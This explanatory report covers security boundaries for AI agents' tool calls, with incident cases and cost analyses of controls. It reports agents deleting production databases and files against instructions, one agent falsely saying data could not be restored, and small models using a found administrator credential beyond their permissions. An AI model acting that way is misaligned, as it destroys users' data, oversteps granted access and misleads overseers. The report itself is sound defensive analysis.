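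Two boundaries were missing. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system prompt explicitly prohibited destructive operations, but nothing between the agent and Railway held the request for approval. Railway's website, which people normally used to delete volumes, delayed each deletion by 48 hours so that customers could undo it, while the programming interface that the agent called deleted the volume at once.

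The volume also contained the customer's backups. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the newest backup elsewhere was three months old. Railway recovered the data from off-site disaster copies that the token couldn't access, but the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). The delay applies to requests from any agent or person, and it would have helped even if the token had been valid for the task.

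### Two more deletions, and what made them reversible

In one of two similar cases that Kaya and colleagues describe, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted an application's production database in July 2025. The founder of the business community SaaStr was building the application and had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. The freeze existed only as an instruction, and the agent could run consequential commands one after another without approval for each. Afterwards the agent wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored, but Replit's rollback feature restored it.

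In February 2026 an agent was moving cloud infrastructure for DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. It used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources, to destroy the resources listed in an out-of-date file. Nothing checked the list against what was live, and the agent had permission to delete both the production database and its automatic snapshots, so the command removed both. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from a snapshot they held internally.

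In all three cases the instructions failed, and the data was recovered from a layer the agent couldn't reach. Kaya and colleagues then tested how much the database itself contributes to recovery by running agents with small open-weight models on nine database systems, with tasks that invited mistakes. With default settings, the share of trials with permanent loss of protected records ranged from zero in 432 trials on Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. The test setup had removed one of MySQL's usual ways to recover data, so a normal MySQL server would probably do better.

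In 215 of the 392 trials with a loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy stored beside the live data. A person might not notice that loss until the next accident. In separate scripted tests on four relational databases, the minimum backup setup that each vendor documents restored every protected record that was lost.

In the same experiments, some databases held an administrator's credential in an ordinary table, a situation similar to that of the PocketOS token. Some agents with restricted permissions used the credential when they found it, mostly to make a change that their own account couldn't make. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. These are small models, and most of the other models that saw the credential didn't use it, but the finding is a reason to treat every secret that an agent can read as part of its authority.

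### Personal files and an inbox

Li and colleagues also mention an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, that deleted a researcher's emails despite explicit instructions not to. The agent could delete mail, and the rule against it was an instruction that the model could fail to follow. A host that held every deletion for approval, or a credential that could read mail but not delete it, would have prevented this. Li and colleagues don't say whether the researcher got the emails back.

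A similar case from November 2026 has a clearer outcome. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked a Claude agent to update page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. According to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*, the agent deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. The agent had permission to delete files, which the task didn't require, and it could do so without confirmation. Baude recovered everything from Dropbox's version history.

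This agent reported its mistake and suggested where to look for the files, but agents can't be relied on to do this. In the experiments by Kaya and colleagues, agents left no usable account of what they had done in at least 20% of the trials in which they caused damage, mostly because they ran out of turns first.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, which rejected the claim. People who had already compromised an employee's computer used the agent or tool, whereas in the other cases it acted on a mistaken reading of its owner's request.

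The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises Binance's initial report of an attack. From one employee's computer, the attackers used an internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' computers. One of those engineers had permission to deploy software, and nine days later the attackers used that permission to reach the systems that authorise transfers.

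The tool had much more authority than an individual employee, since a request from one person's computer could take over colleagues' computers. Binance has not said exactly which check was missing, but its account suggests that the tool did not effectively limit each request to the machines and permissions of the person who made it. That would make the incident a very large case of Hardy's confused deputy, although stolen credentials and malicious software also played a part. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the company's own tool.

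Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, and said that it had replenished 98% of the affected assets. Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) reports that the company is repaying all customers who lost funds, so the unrecovered loss has moved from the customers to Binance. The company also says that it has rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

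Rating that AI tool by its worst possible call would have put it near the top of any list, since someone who controls an engineer's computer can do whatever that engineer can do. Its purpose as an aid to employees might have led to a lower rating. The example also shows that a tool can need a boundary even when the model inside it behaves as designed.

### Why incident reports do not give rates

It is tempting to count such cases and conclude that agents are becoming more dangerous, or that one product is worse than another. The number of reports depends on three things:

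reported incidents = tool calls × harmful incidents per call × share of those that become public

The number of reported incidents is known, but there are no known figures for the number of tool calls, the share of calls that cause harm, or the share of incidents that become public. Ten reports could come from a million calls with one harmful incident per 100,000 calls, all of them made public. They could also come from a billion calls with one harmful incident per million calls, of which 1% became public. The harm rate is ten times higher in the first case. Download figures don't give the number of calls, because they measure installations.

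*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) assembles 487 records of agent-related events but advises against estimating rates from them. It adds that organisations seldom report a control that worked. For example, a fraudulent refund held by the retailer's boundary would be unlikely to make the news.

In 336 of the registry's records a generative AI agent acted, and in 81 of these (24%) somebody suffered real harm. That percentage depends heavily on which kinds of report are counted. Attacks in the wild and accidents without an attacker became public largely because they did harm, and 179 of the 202 such records in the full registry involve a real loss. Researchers' demonstrations and reports of flaws to vendors mostly describe what could happen, and only 5 of those 285 records involve a real loss. The 24% therefore mostly reflects how much of the registry comes from security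 researchers, not how dangerous agents are. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises it to 40%.

Differences in the mix of report types can also create apparent patterns. Among the 336 records, real harm occurred in 8% of those about simple assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems, but the records on assistants are mostly researchers' reports, while those on autonomous systems include many actual events. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full registry the same mix of report types, the shares with real harm were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, from the lowest to the highest of the four levels of autonomy.

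Incident counts also differ between collections. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) draws on 695 incidents from two public databases built mainly on press reports, while the registry has 487 records. The two collections use different definitions and searches. A check of the larger one found 23 relevant cases that its search had missed, or 8.2% of the sample checked.

Individual incident entries can be wrong or out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, still lists "significant data loss" among the consequences, although Railway restored the data within days. Anyone using that entry to estimate how often deletions are permanent would wrongly count this one as permanent.

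Sometimes it isn't clear whether an agent was responsible. In October 2026 the finished edit of a Swedish reality series vanished weeks before broadcast. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human factors and a failed backup but did not entirely rule out AI, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again, but not in time for the planned broadcast date.

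Incident reports are still good evidence that a kind of failure is possible, and they can make up for tests that leave it out. The registry records 92 accidents that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 test cases, contains only attacks, so an agent could pass all of them and still delete a database during a code freeze.

The reports are much less useful for checking consequence ratings. Kumar and colleagues included a field for each agent's tool access, but it is blank in all 487 records because the sources didn't establish what that access was. Too few sources covered reversibility or financial loss for analysis, and 390 records contain nothing on whether a control worked. The retailer therefore can't look up how often refund tools go wrong elsewhere. It can record every call that reaches its own boundary, including allowed calls that nobody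 complained about, and check a random sample against what the customers had asked for.

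## What controls cost to build, run and maintain

Nearly every control described so far takes staff time, including checking a random sample of calls. Researchers have published many more figures on computing costs than on working hours, so a budget based only on published measurements would leave out most of the expense. The budget needs separate entries for seven costs because they arise at different times and grow with different factors.

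| Cost | When the retailer pays it | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Building the shared boundary | Once | The number of places where agents run |
| Describing a tool to the boundary | Once per tool | The number of tools |
| Writing and reviewing a tool's rules | Once per tool, and again when company policy changes | The number of rules |
| Delay and computing | On every call | The number of calls, and how much a check has to read |
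| Lost legitimate work | When the boundary stops a call it should allow | The strictness of the rules |
| Human attention | When a person has to decide about a call | The number of held calls |
| Upkeep | When a tool, a credential or another control changes | The rate of change |

The cost of the first year is then roughly

C = B + Σᵢ (Dᵢ + Wᵢ + Uᵢ + nᵢcᵢ)

B is the cost of the shared boundary. For tool i, D is the cost of describing the tool, W is the cost of writing and reviewing its rules, and U is the cost of upkeep. The tool is called n times, and c is the average cost per call of delay, lost work and attention. Suppose the boundary takes 200 hours to build and each tool takes ten hours to describe and write rules for. Protecting one tool then takes 210 hours, while protecting eight takes 280, or 35 hours each.

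### Building a boundary once

*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) is one of the few accounts of what it takes to share controls among many users. Gore packaged a sandbox, a scanner for agent skills and a tool restriction into SHarD, a version of the open-source agent host Pi that a developer can install with a single command. This took only seven new files and a change to one existing file, because he reused an existing sandbox and scanning service. SHarD is only a demonstration, and its tool restriction consists of two rules that block file deletion commands. Zheng and colleagues wrote much more code for ActPlane, their policy engine in the operating system, with about 3,200 lines of Rust and 1,800 lines that run in the kernel.

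Engineering may not be the slowest part of adding a tool. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) scored ten candidate tools for an automated security-testing system from 0 to 4 on engineering effort, organisational effort, legal authorisation and maintenance. Prowler, which audits cloud settings, runs with one command and scored 1 for engineering. It scored 4 for organisational effort because getting read-only credentials in a tightly governed company can take weeks. PyRIT, which tests AI models with attacks, needed no organisational effort but scored 4 for maintenance because its interfaces change between minor releases.

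Both tools average 2.00, which is a good reason to keep the four scores apart, as Noumi and colleagues recommend. The work also falls to different people. Engineers do the initial work once, compliance staff may repeat theirs for every customer, and maintenance is ongoing. The scores are one team's judgements and cover testing tools instead of runtime boundaries, but the retailer could easily face the same split. Writing a check for `issue_refund` might take an afternoon, while persuading the finance department and the payment processor to issue a narrower credential might take a month.

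### Describing a tool to the boundary

Software can do the easy part of describing a tool. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) generate the list of tools, arguments and types from MCP tool definitions.

The limits that are harder to capture in rules are often missing from the tool definitions. Mondl and colleagues worked with a medical-records agent whose tools had some limits that existed only in the tool server's code. They had Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe these limits into rules. One rule, on the priority field of service requests, fired 280 times in their tests, so leaving it out would have been a serious omission.

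Zheng and colleagues found a similar gap in the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. Of the 1,127 instructions that software could in principle check, only 26.4% named every command and file they referred to. Another 64.2% depended on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depended on the current task.

The retailer's equivalent would be "never refund more than the customer paid". Somebody has to find out which system holds the price, whether that price includes delivery, and whether it already reflects earlier partial refunds. They will probably have to ask the finance department, because the tool descriptions won't contain this information.

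### Drafting rules is cheap

Zheng and colleagues also measured how much work it takes to draft rules. From the same 64 projects, they took 607 instructions that the operating system could enforce and had agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 translate them into ActPlane's rule language. For each instruction, an agent read the instruction, the project and the language reference, then wrote a rule. A compiler checked the rule, and the agent could try once more if the rule failed. All 607 compiled, and only two needed the second attempt.

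The agents took 34 minutes and cost $0.028 per instruction, or about $17 in total. Zheng and colleagues estimate that writing a rule by hand costs roughly $11, which would be about $6,700 for the whole set. They based the $11 on typical US software engineers' pay, so the size of the saving is approximate.

A rule that compiles can still be wrong. Two language-model agents cross-checked all 607 translations, and people reviewed 100 chosen at random. Only models checked the other 507, and they can share the drafter's mistakes. Noumi and colleagues argue more generally that a second checker from the same model family adds little because it tends to fail on the same inputs.

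In a separate experiment on translation mistakes, Claude Opus 4.6 translated 38 of the instructions into rules, and Zheng and colleagues ran agents through 190 situations, 76 of them legitimate. ActPlane wrongly interfered in 18 of the 76, 17 times because a rule was too broad. Rules that were too narrow let some violations through, and ActPlane detected 77.2% of violations overall. After the translating agent saw the evidence from the missed cases and revised its rules once, detection rose to 94.7%, but the revision depended on somebody knowing which cases the rules had missed. A retailer with new rules for `issue_refund` would have to write those test cases itself.

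### Reviewing rules is not

Mondl and colleagues added more checks to the drafting. A model writes rules in Cedar, the language that OBPE uses. Ordinary software then rejects syntax errors, references to tools that don't exist, rules that contradict one another and rules that can never apply. Another model compares the remaining rules with the original text, and the cycle repeats until both checks pass.

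Mondl and colleagues tested automatic translation into Cedar rules on an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent. Hong and colleagues had written the policy with GPT-5.2's help and hand-coded guardrails for only 23 of its rules. The automatic translation covered more of the policy. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs in which the hand-coded guardrails were already active, the Cedar rules blocked a further 42 of 49 runs that contained manipulative requests.

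The rules also blocked 167 of 300 runs on ordinary tasks. The agent tried to write to a medical record in 86 of the 300 runs, and the rules blocked 85 of those. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each across the tests, require the agent to restate which patient it is dealing with and to get confirmation before writing. Mondl and colleagues count the blocked runs as coverage because they did break the written policy, but they didn't measure whether the agent could still do its job. In a hospital, this agent could have entered almost nothing in medical records until somebody changed the agent or the rules.

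In their field testing, Mondl and colleagues saw that developers are likely to turn the protection off entirely if its rules are too restrictive. Only someone who knows a hospital's work can decide whether it should require confirmation before every write.

Suppose an engineer paid $66 an hour spends five minutes reviewing each drafted rule, comparing it with the original instruction and trying one call that should pass and one that should be blocked. The review would cost $5.50 per rule, nearly 200 times the price of the draft. Reviewing 607 rules would take about 50 hours, compared with 34 minutes to draft them. Cheap drafting makes many more rules affordable to write, but each one still needs this review, so the total cost of a policy can easily rise.

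Skipping the review would also leave gaps that nobody sees. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites AgentSpec, a system whose model-written rules covered only about 71% of the constraints they should have.

### Who writes policies in practice

Few deployed products draft policies automatically. Wang and colleagues examined 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. A language model generated the policy in four of the 13 papers on writing policies, but in none of the production systems. Developers and administrators write most production policies in configuration files or code, and end users write some in plain language.

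Plain-language rules are the easiest to write, but many exist only in the prompt. Wang and colleagues count five of 14 production policy layers that work this way. Reliable enforcement generally requires someone who can write code or administer the platform, so a support manager who knows which refunds are suspicious often can't write a rule that reliably blocks them.

Wang and colleagues list 14 policy layers from 11 products. Eleven of the layers are static, meaning that their rules are fixed before the agent starts, and the other three take their rules at the start of each session. Static rules are easy to audit, and an attacker can't change them in the middle of a task. But they become outdated as the platform adds tools, and Wang and colleagues found no production system that rewrote them as it ran. The retailer therefore has to budget for a person to review and update the rules.

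### Delay and computing on every call

Checks in ordinary code add almost no delay. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) reports that a proxy that validates a call's arguments and applies a policy to them added 0.47 milliseconds per call. ActPlane slowed a replay of recorded agent work by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded. It slowed a build of the Linux kernel, which starts far more processes, by up to 8.4% with 100 rules. No rule fired in these tests, so they measure only the time spent checking. A model typically takes two to ten seconds to produce its next step, so the user of a support agent wouldn't notice either delay.

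Checks that call another model are much slower. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) collects published figures that range from about 0.06 milliseconds for a small filter to 13.88 seconds and 14,605 tokens for IPIGuard, with GuardAgent at 6.3 seconds and 6,116 tokens per task. The survey notes that the figures come from different workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

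Percentages can also mislead. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) measures SkillRelayGuard, a defence against attacks that carry over from one session to the next. On average, it used 4.3% of the tokens but 40.2% of the running time, because it added about 91 seconds to each case. It added nearly the same time with Codex CLI (90 seconds) as with Claude Code (86 seconds), but this was 50% of the running time with Codex CLI and 29% with Claude Code, whose runs took longer overall.

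Token costs can also be large. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares defences on 17 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. CaMeL, which separates planning from reading untrusted data, cost $5.40 in paid model use, or about $0.32 per task. FIDES, which labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, cost $76.07, or about $4.47 per task. These are only the extra costs, since the agent's main model ran locally and counted as free. The defended agents could make up to five attempts at a task. Support tickets contain much less material than a desktop session, so the retailer's bill would be lower, but the fourteenfold difference between the two defences is a reason to measure token use before choosing one.

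### Legitimate work that doesn't get done

In the benchmarks described earlier, boundaries often stopped useful work, and the loss varied widely between controls that looked equally strict. *Ajar* (2026) measures how much privilege a defence leaves open beyond what a task requires. Two defences whose scores were less than 0.009 apart differed by 37 percentage points in how much legitimate work they blocked. With Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions, one permission system granted everything a task needed in 82 of 92 tasks, and CaMeL did so in 37 of them.

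Few researchers test whether defenses stop agents from completing ordinary tasks when no attack is under way. *The Price of Safety* (2026) finds that most papers on defending agents' memory report only whether attacks succeed. It cites a case from AgentDojo in which false alarms from an injection detector cut the share of ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

The cost of a wrongly blocked call depends on whether the agent can find another way to finish the ticket. If it can, it takes one extra step; otherwise an employee has to finish the ticket, which might take ten minutes. The retailer should therefore count abandoned tickets separately from refused calls.

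### People who approve everything

An approval step needs only a prompt, so it seems to take almost no work to build. Running it takes the attention of whoever answers the prompts, and that attention runs out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

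A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. An Anthropic experiment provides better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

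The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer would, so 13.6% may be too low for real work. The decline within a session is less easily explained by those low stakes, and it applies directly to the retailer. A supervisor who has approved 50 correct refunds in a row is probably reading the next one less carefully.

People also remove prompts that annoy them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

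Designers have tried several remedies:

- *Remembering approvals.* The user clicks "always allow" and the prompt doesn't return. This is the commonest remedy in Wang and colleagues' survey, and each click permanently widens what the agent may do.
- *Running without a prompt inside a sandbox.* Anthropic reported that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, but somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new capability.
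- *Approving a plan instead of its steps.* Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they actually read plans.
- *Prompting only for risky calls.* A research system called RTBAS stopped every targeted attack in its tests and lost 2% of utility. None of the 21 production systems had adopted it by April 2026.
- *Letting a model decide.* Anthropic made this the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans in August 2026.

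Anthropic's version skips the model for tools that only read and for edits inside the project folder. A fast check examines the remaining calls and wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless ones, so a slower check reconsiders the flagged calls. Together they block 0.4% of harmless calls. In the experiment with testers, the system blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%).

It did less well on real cases, missing 17% of the 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the employee had agreed to the action. Anthropic says the system is not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and the retailer could reasonably say the same of large refunds.

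Ordinary code and human reviewers can share the work. Suppose the agents propose 1,000 refunds a day and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to check each one. Reviewing them all takes more than eight hours, and the checks will be worth little by the afternoon. If code allows refunds below a limit and the supervisor reviews only the largest 50, review takes 25 minutes. The approval prompt should also show the order, the price paid and the customer's message, because a supervisor who sees only an order number and an amount can do little but guess.

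### When a tool changes after approval

The upkeep of a security control is easiest to overlook when a tool update breaks nothing. In version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, a public MCP server, the tool `execute_command` accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an optional argument, `shell`, which selects the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so the update was backward compatible. But a rule that checks commands for one interpreter is no longer enough to establish what will run, because the agent can choose another.

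On the retailer's platform, `send_email` might gain an optional `bcc` argument for hidden copies. The recipient rule would still check only the main address, so a copy could go to an attacker. A boundary that rejects every argument its rules don't mention would prevent this, but it would not detect a change that lets an existing argument accept more values.

Ameur and colleagues designed SchemaCaps to find both kinds of change. A tool's *schema* is the formal description of the arguments it accepts. If A is the set of calls that a schema accepts, an update is backward compatible when

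A(old) ⊆ A(new)

which places no limit on what the new version may add. SchemaCaps looks at the values V that each argument can take, counting a missing argument as a value. It keeps an approval only if, for every argument that affects what the tool may do,

V(new) ⊆ V(old)

By default it treats every argument as one that matters, so it never relies on a server's claim that an argument is harmless. The checks run in a fixed order:

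1. If the server's identity has changed, or the server now labels the tool as more dangerous, suspend the tool.
2. If the schema is the same as before, keep the approval.
3. If an argument is new, has become optional or has a different default value, suspend the tool.
4. For the remaining arguments, test whether every new value was already allowed. If the answer is no or unknown, suspend the tool.

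A suspended tool stays suspended until a person approves the new version, tightens the rules or rejects the update. Checking arguments one at a time fails when a schema links them. For example, a tool that requires either a file's number or its path might later require neither. Either argument could already be missing, so separate checks would not detect that both can now be missing at once. SchemaCaps therefore requires approval whenever the old schema links arguments in this way.

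Ameur and colleagues tried the method on 604 releases of 39 public MCP server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They found 1,197 changes to the schemas of existing tools. Of these, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those widened at least one argument. Most were probably minor, such as a new page-number field. The three authors judged that at least 76 added or widened an argument that affects the tool's authority. These came from a handful of servers, so the total is weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

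The table compares four policies on when to ask a person to approve an existing tool again.

| Ask again when | Approvals needed | Compatible widenings accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the tool's definition changes | 2,004 | 0 |
| The schema changes | 1,197 | 0 |
| SchemaCaps finds a possible widening | 645 | 0 |
| Old calls would stop working | 617 | 412 |

SchemaCaps needs about half as many approvals as a policy that asks for one after every schema change. Each policy would also require approval for the 907 tools that the updates added. If one approval takes ten minutes, 645 take about 108 hours and 2,004 take 334 hours. Ameur and colleagues haven't measured how many of the 645 were unnecessary, and they acknowledge that this many requests may still lead people to approve without looking.

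The check takes little computing time. A decision about a changed tool takes 22 milliseconds at the median, 2.6 seconds at the 99th percentile and 10.5 seconds at worst, and calls wait until it finishes. In a test with artificial schemas, the version of the checker that peer reviewers had read silently accepted 27 of 330 widening changes. Ameur and colleagues then fixed the two faults responsible.

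SchemaCaps can't detect a server that changes what a tool does without changing its schema. Ameur and colleagues examined eight MCP clients and related products, and none appears to ask for approval again when a schema widens, although they couldn't determine this for two. VS Code, for example, keeps an approval as long as the tool keeps its name.

The retailer writes its own eight tools, so it can do much of this more simply. A developer who changes a tool's arguments can update its rules and consequence rating in the same code review. SchemaCaps would be most useful for third-party servers that the retailer installs.

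### Controls that interfere with one another

A control that works alone may fail when combined with another. Gore set up four kinds of control on Claude Code and Codex: a content filter against injected instructions, a skill scanner, tool restrictions and a sandbox. The content filter flagged the skill scanner as an attempted injection, which broke the scanning. Gore had to switch the filter off except during the tests written specifically for it, where it triggered in only one of nine. He left the filter out of SHarD.

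The sandbox's network filter also conflicted with Codex's own network proxy. Both tried to take the same role on the machine, and Gore could not get them to run together, so the Codex set-up had no network filtering. Claude Code lost its connection to the model until he permitted traffic to an outside monitoring service. This is one researcher's experience with a few products, and other combinations may cause no problems. But fixing such conflicts takes time that no estimate for a single control would include, and going from four controls to eight raises the number of pairs to test from six to 28.

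A disabled control can also be worse than having no control if the people who depend on it don't know it is off. The retailer should periodically check that each boundary still refuses a forbidden call, such as a test refund above the limit.

### The hours that nobody has recorded

Shahriar and colleagues sorted 92 papers on agent defenses by how they report costs. Only 18 (19.6%) measure security, completed work, tokens and delay together. Another 23 leave out computing costs, 15 leave out completed work, and 36 (39.1%) discuss cost only in words or in theory.

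None of the 18 most complete papers counts working hours, so none reports the time needed to describe a tool, write and review its rules, and keep them current for a year on a working platform. Gore reports the number of files he wrote, Noumi and colleagues report scores, and the $11 per rule in Zheng and colleagues' comparison comes from wages. Published research almost never includes figures for this labor, although it probably makes up most of what a company with many tools would pay.

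The retailer can collect its own figures by timing the work on its first two tools. It should record the time spent on the shared boundary separately from the time spent on each tool. Otherwise the first tool will seem to take far more work than it did, and the company may abandon the project just before the remaining tools become quick to protect.

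## Choosing which tools to protect first

The retailer has consequence grades for its eight tools and can measure how long each control takes to build. Neither is enough on its own to decide which tools to protect first, because the most dangerous tool may also take the longest to protect. The engineers also need to estimate how much loss each tool is likely to cause and how much of that loss a control would prevent.

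### The decision as a model

Let Eᵢ be the loss that the retailer expects from tool i in a year with no new control. It equals the expected number of harmful calls times the average harm of one. If the retailer expects 25 bad refunds a year at an average of $2,400, then E for `issue_refund` is $60,000. A control removes a share rᵢ of that loss and takes hᵢ hours. With H hours available, the retailer wants to

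maximise Σ rᵢEᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ hᵢxᵢ ≤ H

where xᵢ is 1 if the engineers build control i and 0 if they don't. Nothing in between counts, since a half-written check stops no calls. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after a hiker who has to choose what to pack under a weight limit.

A tool's consequence grade covers only the harm of one call. `send_email` has a lower grade than `issue_refund`, but its expected loss can be higher if agents call it much more often.

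The hours counted for a control should include both building and running it. Suppose a check that rejects refunds above the order's price takes six hours to build and prevents $54,000 of loss a year, or $9,000 per hour of work. A supervisor who approved all 1,000 refunds a day, at 30 seconds each, would spend about 3,040 hours a year on them. If these approvals prevented the same loss, they would save about $18 per hour of work.

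### The retailer's 40 hours

All the figures in this table are invented. Losses are in thousands of dollars a year.

| Tool | Control | Expected loss | Share removed | Loss removed | Hours | Removed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `run_sql` | Interpret and check every command | 200 | 90% | 180 | 60 | 3.0 |
| `issue_refund` | Reject amounts above the order's price | 60 | 90% | 54 | 6 | 9.0 |
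| `share_file` | Allow only a folder of manuals and return labels | 40 | 75% | 30 | 5 | 6.0 |
| `send_email` | Check the recipient against the ticket's customer | 90 | 60% | 54 | 12 | 4.5 |
| `read_customer_record` | Return only the record of the ticket's sender | 50 | 60% | 30 | 10 | 3.0 |

The other three tools, `search_kb`, `read_ticket` and `draft_reply`, have expected losses too small to justify controls of their own.

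By working in order of expected loss removed per hour, the team can protect `issue_refund`, `share_file`, `send_email` and `read_customer_record` in 33 hours, which removes $168,000 of expected loss. If it worked strictly in order of consequence, it would start with `run_sql`, which takes 60 hours to protect, and run out of time after 40 hours with no tools protected.

That comparison is a little unfair to consequence order, because a sensible team would see that `run_sql` didn't fit, move on to the next tool, and end up protecting the same four tools. Consequence order also doesn't require anyone to guess how often a tool will go wrong. But it gives no reason to skip a tool, and engineers may be reluctant to leave the worst one for later.

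The team can do much better by looking for a control on `run_sql` that takes less time. Suppose that a read-only database credential takes four hours to set up and removes $140,000 of the tool's expected loss, because the agent can no longer delete or change anything with it. That is $35,000 per hour, so the credential comes first. The team can then protect the other four tools too, removing a total of $308,000 of expected loss in 37 hours. Adding the full 60-hour boundary would remove only another $40,000, since the credential already prevents most of the same losses.

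The four-hour estimate is based on the assumptions that no legitimate task writes to the database through `run_sql` and that the database's administrators will agree to the change. If either is wrong, the work on the credential could take much longer than the work on the code.

Ranking by loss per hour can also miss the best choice. With 60 hours and no read-only option, the team would still protect the same four tools, removing $168,000 of loss and leaving 27 hours, too few for `run_sql`. Protecting `run_sql` alone would remove $180,000. With 20 hours, the team would protect `issue_refund` and `share_file`, removing $84,000 and leaving too little time for any other tool. Protecting `issue_refund` and `send_email` instead would take 18 hours and remove $108,000.

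These failures happen when some controls take up a large share of the budget. A simple fix is to compare the controls chosen from the ranked list with the best single control that fits the budget, and use whichever option has the higher total. This always achieves at least half of the best possible total. Five controls have 32 combinations, so a spreadsheet can try them all, and 20 controls have only about a million.

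### A bundle for each tier

Ranking individual controls requires an estimate for every tool, which means a lot of guessing on a platform with hundreds of tools. An alternative is to sort the tools into a few tiers and build one set of controls for each tier.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes classifying the tools of agents that administer Kubernetes clusters by what the tools can do. *Observe* tools only read, *propose* tools prepare a change for a person to review, and *act* tools make the change. The rules also depend on the environment and treat deletion separately.

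| Kind of tool | Development | Staging (a rehearsal copy) | Production | The retailer's tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Runs | Runs | Runs | `search_kb`, `read_ticket`, `read_customer_record` |
| Propose | Runs | Runs | Runs, and a person reviews the result | `draft_reply` |
| Act | Runs | Runs and notifies someone | Waits for approval | `send_email`, `share_file`, `issue_refund` |
| Destructive | Waits for approval | Waits for approval | Refused | `run_sql` |

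Each kind of tool has several controls. Tools that read logs remove passwords and personal data before returning anything. An approval for an act tool covers one exact call, as in OBPE, and expires. An agent may keep restarting a service it can't fix, so there are limits on the number of changes and a circuit breaker that stops the agent after repeated failures. In production, the cluster blocks deletions even if an agent uses a stolen token to bypass the gateway.

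The retailer would benefit most from copying the design's use of a propose version for every act tool. It already has `draft_reply` as the propose version of `send_email`, and a `propose_refund` tool could add refunds to a queue for staff to pay in batches. Agents could then do most of their work without access to the riskier versions.

The tiers save work because engineers build each bundle once and then assign tools to it. But tools in the same tier can differ a lot. `read_customer_record` would run without approval in production, although it is the retailer's clearest privacy risk. All 1,000 refunds a day would wait for a supervisor, though most are for small amounts. The bundles therefore also need to account for arguments, as Podala Narasimha's design does for some tools. His sample policy lets an agent change how many copies of a service are running but not reduce the number to zero.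 He has not measured how well the design works or what it costs.

The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, give similar advice in joint guidance summarised by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. A policy engine should judge every call by what it touches and what happens if it goes wrong. High-impact calls go to a person, however confident the model is, and low-impact calls run unattended if confidence is high. Ignoring the model's confidence for high-impact calls is sensible, because a manipulated model can be confidently wrong. The same problem affects low-impact calls, but mistakes there do less harm.

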